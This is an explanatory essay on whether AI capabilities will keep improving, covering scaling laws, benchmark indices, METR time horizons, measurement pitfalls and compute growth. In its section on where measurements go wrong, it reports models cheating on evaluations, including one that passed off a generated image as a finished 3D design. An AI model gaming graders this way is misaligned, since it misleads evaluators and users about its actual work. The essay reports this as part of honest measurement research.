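# Will AI Keep Improving, and Do the Limits of Its Designers Set a Bound?

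## The two claims and the terms needed to test them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds machines to do tasks that require thought when people do them, such as translating a letter, proving a theorem or finding the fault in a program. Its leading products are now general-purpose systems, which can do many such tasks. The best known are built on language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, states that leading systems pass licensing exams in law and medicine and write working software on request. They could do neither reliably when the chatbot ChatGPT launched three years earlier. According to the report, most experts expect AI to keep improving.

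The first claim is that AI capabilities will keep improving, where a capability is something a system can do, as shown by its success on defined tasks. The second is that the people who design AI are limited in their intelligence, in what they have written down, in how well they understand what they are building, and in number, and that these limits bound what AI can become. A system can keep improving for a long time while staying below a bound, so the second claim is a weaker reason to reject the first than it looks, although people usually offer it as one.

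### Three questions inside the first claim

"AI will keep improving" combines three questions: whether improvement will continue from here, how fast it will go, and whether it will ever stop. People often use evidence about one to answer another. A year of rising test scores is evidence about the pace of improvement and weaker evidence about the next year, but it provides very little evidence about a final limit. Matter and energy are finite, so improvement presumably stops somewhere, but it doesn't follow that it will stop soon.

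People mean different things when they complain that AI is "hitting a wall". *AI in 2030*, a report by the research organisation Epoch AI that Google DeepMind commissioned, separates several of them. One is that the formulas linking training effort to a model's error are about to break down, but Epoch finds little public evidence of this. Another is that the formulas hold but results on useful tasks disappoint. A third is that the methods still work but the money, chips, electricity and data for the next step are harder to get. Epoch finds this third reading compelling, and it concerns the pace of progress. Some people even use the phrase for the discovery that computing power used when a model answers a question can bring larger gains than computing power used to train it, though this is hardly a limit on progress.

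A ceiling is a level that capability cannot pass, and a slowdown is a fall in its rate of growth. The two are hard to tell apart while capability is still rising. Suppose a score rises by 10 points in the first year and each later gain is nine tenths of the one before (10, 9, 8.1, 7.3, and so on). The gains never add up to 100, so there is a ceiling, but the first several years would give little sign of it. If the yearly gains are instead 10 divided by the number of the year (10, 5, 3.3, 2.5, and so on), progress slows much faster at first, yet the total eventually passes any level. It takes more than 12,000 years to pass 100, so for forecasting purposes a severe enough slowdown can be equivalent to a ceiling. A record of slowing progress therefore cannot establish a ceiling by itself. There must also be a reason why capability should stop at some level.

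### Four versions of the second claim

A designer-limit argument is any argument that the limits of the people who build AI set a bound on what AI can become. There are at least four such arguments, and they lead to different predictions.

The most sweeping version is the principle that no maker can produce something that surpasses the maker. If so, an AI system's scores on any task should climb towards what its builders can do and stop there. This is easy to test, because one task on which a system clearly outperforms its builders counts against the unrestricted principle. A defender must then say which abilities the principle covers, and whether the "maker" is an engineer, a company or everybody whose work went into the machine.

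If the maker is taken to be everybody, the argument for a limit is about data. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so, on this argument, they can match the best of that text but not exceed it. This ceiling may be far above the level of the engineers, because the text includes the work of mathematicians and surgeons who never built an AI system. Progress should flatten near the best human performance wherever a system learns only from human work. The argument gives no reason to expect a limit where a system gets its feedback from another source, such as a proof checker or the result of a game.

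Other critics think AI will plateau because the field does not understand what intelligence is or has committed itself to the wrong method. If they are right, adding computing power and data should eventually stop improving AI, and progress should resume once someone finds a better method. This limit applies only to current methods and leaves open how far AI could go with others. The claim is also hard to refute, because a critic can always place the plateau just beyond the current systems. To make it worth testing, critics have to name tasks that present methods will not master.

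The remaining version holds that researchers are few, that they find the easy ideas first, and that each further advance takes more research effort (the work of people and machines that goes into improving AI) than the last. On this view, no level of capability is out of reach, but progress will slow unless research effort grows fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. The size of the slowdown has to be determined by measurement.

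Either of these arguments could fail without the other failing. A program that beats its own designers at some task counts against the principle that their limits bound what they build, but has no bearing on the worry about a shortage of researchers. A year of poor progress is equally consistent with a shortage of researchers, a wrong choice of method, or a delay in building data centres.

### How a language model is made

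All four arguments assume something about what designers contribute. Designers choose the structure of a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has an adjustable strength, a number called a parameter or weight. A training algorithm compares the network's output with a target, adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The features the network ends up using, such as edges and shapes in a network for images, come from this process rather than from rules the designers wrote.

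Training begins with pretraining on text, which software first splits into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the tokens before it, and training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the objective as the sum, over all positions in the text, of the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the actual token. The average of these logarithms, with the sign reversed, is the loss, the standard measure of a language model's error. The loss would be zero only if the model assigned a probability of 1 to every actual token, which no predictor could do on real text because writers are not fully predictable.

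After pretraining, a model has broad knowledge but does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers therefore train it further on curated pairs of instructions and responses, and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward sometimes comes from human preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it comes from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests or the answer to an equation is right. This matters for the argument about data because the target in pretraining is whatever a person wrote, while under an automatic check any solution that works earns the reward, including one that nobody has ever written down.

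Using a trained model also takes computing power, called inference compute. Reasoning systems use much of it on intermediate steps before they give an answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier gains came largely from larger models, more data and more computing power in pretraining, but since January 2025 they have come increasingly from later training stages and extra inference compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that later training can change task performance substantially while pretraining compute stays the same. Even good evidence of problems in pretraining would therefore apply to only one of several stages.

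Developers have three inputs. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Data is the material the model learns from. Algorithms are the methods, including the network's design and its training procedure, and a better algorithm needs less compute to reach the same performance. Epoch AI treats compute as the input that sets the pace of progress, arguing that the most valuable algorithmic ideas are those that let developers use more compute, and that compute can itself generate training data. This view is contestable, and Epoch calls it a key uncertainty, because capabilities could improve faster than it forecasts if compute is not the bottleneck.

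### What a cut in error costs

Researchers can predict fairly precisely how pretraining improves with more input. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, training data and training compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that this error, measured as loss, falls as a power law in each of these, with some trends holding across more than seven orders of magnitude. In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor divides the error (or the part of it that training can remove) by a fixed factor.

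Training compute is roughly

C = 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 stands for about two operations per parameter to process a token and four more to work out how the weights should change. With C fixed, a developer can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. Kaplan and colleagues favoured size: for ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that size and text should grow in equal proportion, by a little over three times each. To test this they built Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better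 on nearly every test.

Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is optimal only for reaching the lowest loss on a fixed training budget. A developer who expects heavy use will train a smaller model well past that ratio, because small models are cheaper to run.

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss:

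L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, the part of text that nobody could guess. The second term is the penalty for having a finite model, and the third the penalty for training it on a finite amount of text. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, re-estimated the constants and got

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For Chinchilla's size and data, the formula gives a loss of about 1.974, which is 0.157 above the floor E. If a developer always divides compute optimally between N and D, both penalties shrink in proportion to C raised to the power −ab/(a+b), here −0.178. Halving them therefore takes 2^(1/0.178), or about 49 times the compute. (With the original exponents it would take about 88 times, so the correction considerably reduced the predicted compute needed for the same improvement.) From Chinchilla onward, each step in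 the table multiplies compute by 49.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss above the floor | Total loss | Typical probability given to the correct next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10^23 | 0.157 | 1.974 | 13.9% |
| 2.9 × 10^25 | 0.078 | 1.896 | 15.0% |
| 1.4 × 10^27 | 0.039 | 1.856 | 15.6% |
| 6.8 × 10^28 | 0.020 | 1.837 | 15.9% |

Equal absolute cuts in loss require even steeper increases in compute. Starting from Chinchilla, the first cut of 0.04 multiplies the compute needed by about 5, the second by a further 11, and the third by a further 62. No amount of compute could achieve a fourth cut of that size, because after the third the loss would be less than 0.04 above the floor.

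This is what people mean by diminishing returns, and how much they slow progress depends on how fast the inputs grow. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for frontier language models, the most capable of their date, has grown fivefold each year since 2020. If all of that compute went into pretraining by this recipe, a 49-fold increase would take about two and a half years. The formula implies a slowdown, but exponential growth in spending can hide it for as long as that growth continues.

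The formula also contains a limit, E, which is set by the text. It has no term for the engineers' intelligence or for the level at which a person would score. E is an estimate, 1.69 in the original fit and 1.82 in the corrected one.

### How far to trust the formula

The Chinchilla formula is a curve fitted to the past results of particular models on particular text. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 data points from the colours of a chart in the original paper and found that the published constants fit them badly. The fitting software had stopped too early, as the original team later confirmed, and rounding in the printed version added to the error. The faulty constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, but Chinchilla itself was trained on about 20, which is also what the corrected constants give. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla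 Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the original paper left the exact sizes of its models ambiguous, by as much as 15.2 percent. They refitted the formula under three readings of those sizes, and the best ratio stayed near 20 each time. The rule therefore holds up reasonably well within the range of the original experiments.

The formula is less reliable for extrapolation. It adds the penalty for size to the penalty for data, as if the two were independent. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) found that they interact, and that the additive form errs by several percent where size and data are most out of balance. The paper's replacement formula raises the sum of the two penalties to a fitted power before adding E. On the paper's own set of training runs, this cut the average error on the largest held-out models from 5.17 to 0.70 percent. On a second set, the two forms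 had nearly equal errors (2.46 and 2.31 percent). The choice of form matters more in practice than these errors suggest, because at frontier scale the two forms' estimates of the best ratio of tokens to parameters can differ by a factor of 100.

Even with the form settled, the data may not determine the constants. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) applied the standard fitting procedure to four published sets of training runs, then searched for other constants that matched the same runs at least as well. When extended to 300 times the largest training run, these equally good fits differed by factors of between 14 and 146 in the compute they predicted for a given loss. Part of that spread comes from careless optimisation, since the standard fits missed the best achievable match by 2 to 180 percent. But on an artificial data set, two fits within 1 percent of the best possible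 match still differed by a factor of about 75. Under all these revisions, error keeps falling and each further reduction takes more compute, but a forecast that relies on the exact constants many orders of magnitude beyond the data has little support.

### Why lower error is not the same as a new capability

People want models to succeed at tasks, and task success is only loosely related to loss. The corrected formula gives a predicted loss of about 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, a difference that looks negligible. But on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 academic subjects, Gopher scored 60.0 percent and Chinchilla 67.6. Chinchilla still did worse than Gopher in four of those subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic.

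In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), the training data define a curve of capabilities, the loss determines a point on the curve, and the scaling law gives the resources needed to reach that point. The curve may not be smooth or always rise. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with falling loss in only 18 of them, or 39 percent. In the rest, it was noisy, showed no trend, jumped suddenly, rose and then fell, or got worse throughout. Some of this may be due to the experimental set-up, since one task with no visible trend in one group of models showed a clearer trend in a group that covered a wider range of losses. Still, a falling loss curve is not enough to predict what the next model will be able to do.

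Sudden jumps in ability have attracted the most attention. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that no one could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) restates the idea in terms of error, reporting that on some tasks models of any size do no better than guessing until their loss drops below a certain threshold. One objection is that the jumps come from how researchers score the tasks. Lourie and colleagues grant that a different measure sometimes removes a jump, but point to other cases where the jump remains. A flat score may be a plateau or the approach to a threshold, so on its own it neither establishes nor rules out a ceiling. Epoch AI therefore limits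 its forecasts to tasks on which models already show some progress, where further scaling has usually brought more.

Small gains can also add up to large ones. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider a task of many steps in which a model gets each step right with probability p and any mistake is fatal. The chance of finishing t steps is p^t, so the longest task it completes with probability s has length

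H = ln(s)/ln(p)

At 99 percent accuracy per step, a system has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9 percent, the task can be about 693 steps long. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which is barely visible on a test of single steps, therefore makes the feasible task ten times longer.

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant through the task and that the model never repairs an error. Sinha and colleagues found the first assumption to be false. They gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked them to keep a running total, which requires no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B got the first step almost perfectly right, but its accuracy fell below 50 percent within 15 turns, partly because models made more mistakes when their own earlier mistakes were in their context. Larger models lasted longer, and models that reasoned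 before answering did not show this effect of earlier mistakes. How far the compounding goes depends on whether accuracy per step keeps rising towards 100 percent. If it stayed at 99 percent, task length would stay at 69 steps. Formulas for pretraining loss do not establish whether accuracy per step will keep rising.

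## How to measure whether AI systems are improving

Training loss is a poor guide to what a model can do, so researchers measure capability by giving models tasks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Two models tested on the same benchmark are easy to compare, but models released several years apart seldom have a useful benchmark in common. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that scores become so high that the test no longer distinguishes between models. New tests have the opposite problem, because a test hard enough for the best models of 2026 would have given most models of 2023 a score near zero.

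There are two prominent ways round this. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale. The time horizon, devised by the research organisation METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), measures the length of task a model can complete instead of its score.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

The method behind the ECI comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) presents as a way to compare models that never took the same tests. It borrows from educational testing, where examiners face the same problem with students who sat different papers. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

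score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch compares the programming test WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, with the puzzle test ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. Both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39 percent on WeirdML and 25 percent on ARC-AGI. At 150, it should score 59 and 72 percent. Going from 20 to 80 percent takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. The steeper test therefore separates similar models well but stops being useful sooner as models improve.

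Different benchmarks can be placed on the same scale because some models have taken more than one of them. Suppose an old model and a middling one both took an easy test, and the middling one and a new one both took a hard test. The first pair of scores gives the gap between the old and middling models, and the second gives the gap between the middling and new ones. Adding the two gaps compares the old model with the new one, even though they took no test in common. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. The fit uses only their scores, with no assumption about how capability should grow over time or with computing power.

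The scale has no maximum, and its units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scores every other model relative to those two, so a score of 160 means little by itself.

In November 2026 Epoch changed how it estimates these numbers but kept the formula above. Previously, it found a single best value for each unknown and estimated the uncertainty by repeating the fit on resampled data. The new method, which is Bayesian, starts with wide ranges of possible capabilities, difficulties and slopes, and weights each combination by how well it fits the observed scores. The published ECI is the weighted average over those combinations, and its 90 percent interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Epoch also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10 and 90 percent, the range where scores are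 informative.

Epoch AI's *Publications* page lists better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models as benefits of the change. Direct comparisons matter because two models' intervals can overlap even when one model is probably better. Each combination of values in a Bayesian fit includes one for each model, so a researcher can count how often one model's value is higher.

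A single overall score doesn't show how a model's abilities vary between skills. According to Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry* page, GPT-6 Astra led the general index in September 2026 with 166. It scored 170 on the mathematics benchmarks alone, but 164 on software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* splits the scale into four and adds human baselines. It estimates that the best models reached the level of a skilled generalist in agentic tasks (those in which a model uses tools to take actions) around the summer of 2026, while human experts still led in fluid intelligence.

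### Measuring by the length of the task

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50 percent time horizon, the time humans typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR measures human times by hiring professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours would count as two hours. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses expert estimates or times from quality checks.

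METR then gives the model software that lets it use tools and act over many steps, and runs it six times on each task. The results go into a logistic curve, which has the same shape as the one in the ECI:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log₂H − log₂t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, H is the 50 percent horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR reads off the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50 and 80 percent. It measures difficulty by human working time, which makes the result easier to interpret than an ECI score but requires assuming that longer tasks are harder for the model.

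A model's 50 percent and 80 percent horizons can be far apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model, but an 80 percent horizon of only 27 minutes. If a model had a constant chance of a fatal mistake in every minute, its 80 percent horizon would be about a third of its 50 percent one, or 93 minutes in this case. The much larger gap suggests that length is only part of what makes a task hard. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest the same. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

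A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model can do everything a person can do in two hours, or that it works for two hours. It is usually several times faster than the person. The comparison is also with a newcomer, and a task that takes a freelance contractor two hours may take much less time for someone who already knows the project.

METR estimates a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Claude Mythos Preview then reached roughly 16 hours (Faster, Please!, *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*). METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It added the Mythos result in May 2026, and that was still the newest on the chart in early September. The time horizon is not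 much use for the strongest models of late 2026 until METR has longer tasks.

### Whether progress has sped up

Both yardsticks show large gains since 2023. Whether the gains are coming faster is harder to establish, because a few good releases can make a steady trend appear to speed up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50 percent horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from the second version of WeirdML. On a logarithmic scale, a horizon that doubles at regular intervals appears as a straight line, so only growth faster than this steady doubling counts as acceleration.

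Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure, from the slowest, a straight line, to the fastest, a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. A flexible curve can fit old data well and still predict badly, so Epoch fitted each curve to the early releases only, measured its error on later ones, then added another observation and repeated this. It judged the curves mainly by their prediction error over the following six months. Epoch also prepared the data in four ways, one of which interpolates between releases, to check that the result did not depend on how often companies release models.

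Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines fit those three best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. WeirdML showed no acceleration, perhaps because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent training has not targeted those conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change with much confidence.

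Several other accelerating curves fit almost as well as the pair of lines, so the study cannot show whether progress sped up once or kept accelerating. Its three positive results also come mostly from mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and developers can most easily use reinforcement learning.

Later data favour a single change of pace, at least on the ECI. In a September 2026 update, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, put the break in April 2024 and the two rates at about 8 and 15. The size of the acceleration depends on where one divides the data, but both analyses find a substantial one. These are some of the record-setting models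 in the September data, which predate the Bayesian revision:

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

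The intervals are too wide to rank neighbouring models reliably, but the rise over three years is far larger than any of them. The straight line, whose last data point was Claude Fable 5, also predicted a later score closely. Its prediction for 3 September 2026 was 165.3, with a 90 percent range of 162.0 to 170.8, and GPT-6 Astra, which began its release that day, scored 166. One success over three months is modest evidence, and METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic put the company's recent pace at about twice the earlier one, according to Zvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

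*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises a more basic objection. It argues that nobody has a scale on which one unit always stands for the same amount of capability, and that without one, "accelerating" and "slowing" have no clear meaning. On the ECI, which gains count as equal depends on the assumed logistic curve, and other S-shaped curves could fit the scores just as well. The time horizon has the same weakness. If every hour counted equally, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would exceed all the progress before it.

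The ECI and the time horizon show similar rates of improvement. Epoch AI found that, when the index launched, 5 ECI points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or once every 130 days, which is very close to METR's own trend since 2023. But Lewis doubts that the two measures are independent. Test-makers choose tasks that separate the models available at the time, and a change in how they choose could produce the same bend in both curves.

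This is a serious problem for claims that progress is accelerating or that one release was twice the advance of another. It is a much smaller problem for the claim that models are improving. A model that does better across dozens of tests is probably the better model, however the scale is spaced, and Lewis accepts that the ordering roughly holds.

### From 16 hours to a working month

Time horizons lend themselves to extrapolation. A working month is about 167 hours (2,000 hours a year divided by twelve). Going from 16 hours to 167 is a 10.4-fold increase, or about 3.4 doublings (log₂ 10.4). The date when horizons reach a month then depends on the doubling time, and METR's data have yielded several estimates of it. METR first reported about seven months. The writer Dror Poleg, who charts METR's results, gives about 188 days for the whole series and about 129 for the period since 2023. In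 January 2026 METR estimated 89 days for models released since 2024, but in March it corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure. *METR Time Horizons* summarises the recent trend as a doubling about every 3.5 months, which is about tenfold growth a year.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Days to reach 167 hours | Date, counting from April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | models since 2024, January estimate | about 300 | February 2027 |
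| 129 days | models since 2023 | 436 | June 2027 |
| 207 days | close to the original seven months | 700 | March 2028 |

The calculation assumes that the doubling time stays constant and that 16 hours is the right starting point. The second assumption matters about as much as the first. Claude Opus 4.6's interval of 5 to 66 hours leaves between 1.3 and 5.1 doublings to go. At 129 days each, they would take 173 to 653 days, a wider range than the one in the table.

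The June 2027 projection also assumes that succeeding half the time is good enough. If the ratio between Claude Opus 4.5's 50 and 80 percent horizons held for a model with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours, that model's 80 percent horizon would be about an hour and a half. Reaching a month at 80 percent would then take 6.8 doublings, twice as many as at 50 percent. At 129 days per doubling, the date would move to the second half of 2028. METR finds that the two horizons grow at similar rates, so the delay should not keep lengthening.

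METR's extrapolation to month-long tasks applies to tasks like the ones it tested, which are self-contained, well specified, and have results that software can check. Few people spend a month on work like that. The extrapolation is a reasonable estimate of when models might finish very long software tasks of this kind, but METR's tasks don't provide the evidence needed to predict when AI will automate a month of someone's job.

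### Where the measurements go wrong

Saturation is the easiest failure to spot, because scores bunch near the top. When FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 percent. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98 percent, or all but one of the 43 problems in the current set. The benchmark can register almost no further progress, though AI may well keep improving at mathematics. People sometimes mistake the flat line at the top of such a chart for a limit on AI's abilities.

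Saturation also makes every estimate that relies on the test less precise. In the toy model of *A benchmark is a sensor*, a score of 50 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4 determines a model's ECI to within 0.75 points, but a score of 95 percent determines it only to within 4. The toy model assumes equal noise at every score. Epoch's new method assumes less noise near the top, and its formulas imply that precision falls by a factor of about 2.3, rather than five. Harder tests would help under either assumption, but they were already scarce for Claude Mythos Preview. hugobowne notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that most benchmarks in Anthropic's own version of the index were below the model's level, which widened the uncertainty in its score.

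Faulty test items lower scores, while leaked ones raise them. A wrong answer key or an over-strict check fails correct solutions, which keeps scores below 100 percent. A model that saw the problems in training scores higher without being more skilled, which shows up as a drop in its score on new problems of the same kind. SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can repair real software, had both defects. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of its problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the full set of 500. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Epoch corrected FrontierMath in June 2026 after errors turned up in 42 percent of its problems. Scores from the old and corrected versions can't be combined to measure a trend.

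A model can also cheat by earning the reward without doing the task. The score doesn't show this, so someone has to look at how the model got its result. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs, which human reviewers then check and rescore where necessary. The Remote Labor Index, a test of real freelance projects, reports an example from an architecture job. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture of a redesigned bathroom, which it had made with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture supposedly showed was crude and misshapen, but a judge that looked only at the picture would have given it credit.

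The main problem with current time-horizon estimates is that they rely on too few long tasks, which stretches their confidence intervals upwards. METR needs tasks on both sides of a model's limit to locate it. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so few remained that could show where it would start to fail. Lee quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that the apparent speed-up in early 2026 could be a statistical artefact, which is right based on the time-horizon data alone.

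The most important bias is towards work that software can check automatically. METR found that models perform substantially worse when it scores their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the software changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, because of poor code quality and broken project conventions.

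Replacing the tests with an AI judge does not fix this yet. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, researchers calibrated an AI judge on earlier models, where it agreed with human evaluators. But it gave two newer models success rates of 17.9 and 18.8 percent, while human evaluators gave them 6.3 and 8.3 percent. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so its results were better evidence of improvement than of how good the models were.

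### Benchmark gains and real output

The Remote Labor Index is a useful check because its projects come from paid work, including architecture, video, audio and data analysis, and people compare each result with what a professional delivered. When the index launched, the best system matched or beat the professional on 2.5 percent of projects. Less than a year later, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 percent. Some of that gain came from a better set-up, with a second AI agent criticising the work and a budget of up to $150 per project. Even so, the sixfold rise suggests that AI systems are improving at messy work as well as on tidy tests. Claude Fable 5 still failed about five projects in six, so it is hardly a replacement for freelancers.

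The index also shows a limit of time horizons. METR's central assumption, that tasks which take people longer are harder for models, works for software but fails on the index's wider mix of jobs. Across its projects, models did no worse on work that had taken the professional longer. A model may be unable to transcribe music that a person can transcribe quickly, yet finish hours of coding in minutes. Progress outside software can still be fast. In a study of nine benchmarks covering fields such as science, robotics and self-driving, METR found rates of improvement broadly similar to its original seven-month doubling, from very different starting levels.

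AI systems also do poorly on other tests of professional work. In November 2026 Epoch tried six models, including the top two on its index, on tasks from its daily work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The College Fix's *Far from human level* reports that every system tested scored zero on the hardest tier of Agents' Last Exam, a Berkeley test with more than 1,500 tasks from 55 occupations. A zero from one round of testing doesn't show whether scores are rising. On FrontierMath Tier 4, they rose from near the bottom of the scale to the top in 14 months.

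Economic output is a less direct measure of AI capability. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), whose results MIT Sloan published in September, found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match. Much of the extra code may be worth little, or releases may have risen less because writing code is only part of making a product. For example, if coding took 36 percent of the time needed for a release and became 2.8 times as fast, while the other work took as long as before, releases would rise by 30 percent. This is only an illustration, because the study's figures measure activity rather than speed, but it shows how a large gain in one skill can lead to a small gain in output. The download result is stronger evidence against treating extra code as extra value.

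Workers report larger benefits. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondents said the value of their work had changed by a factor of between 1.4 and 2, though METR gives reasons to doubt the size of the effect. People are poor judges of how productive they would have been without a tool, so the software releases deserve more weight.

The sharpest dispute is about how fast AI systems are improving rather than how capable they are now. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that the length of real research task OpenAI's systems could handle at 80 percent success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than those extrapolations predict. METR has always held that real work is messier than its tasks, so it would expect a shorter horizon on real work. But if that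 horizon also grows more slowly, the gap widens each month, and a doubling time measured on tidy tasks cannot predict when AI systems will be able to do other work. Four months of data from one company are too little to establish slower growth, and the Remote Labor Index, where the success rate rose sixfold in under a year, points the other way.

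## How far computing power can keep growing

Anyone who extrapolates the ECI or time-horizon trends assumes, usually without saying so, that developers will keep using much more compute each year. Training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in total, according to Epoch AI's figures of November 2026. Few technologies have expanded that fast. Mobile phone adoption only doubled each year at its peak, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a 2024 study of what might stop the growth.

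### Where the fivefold growth comes from

The compute of a training run is the product of four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × fraction of peak speed achieved × running time

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 72 days. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, so at full speed the run would have reached 10^26 FLOP. The run used 4 × 10^25, so the chips averaged about 40 percent of their peak speed.

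Developers can raise any of these numbers, but they have relied mostly on buying more chips, followed by longer runs and faster chips, according to Epoch AI's 2025 report for Google DeepMind. Developers may not gain much more from lengthening runs. A year-long run finishes on year-old chips and methods, and a competitor who starts later with better ones can overtake it. Epoch cites reports that frontier runs have settled at around two months.

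Training compute grows about fivefold a year, mostly because spending is rising. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training rises 3.5-fold a year and that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 1.49 times as much performance each year. Multiplying the two gives 5.2, close to the fivefold growth in compute. If training budgets froze at today's level, compute would still grow 1.49-fold a year, but a fivefold increase would take about four years instead of one.

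### The share of the world's chips that one run can take

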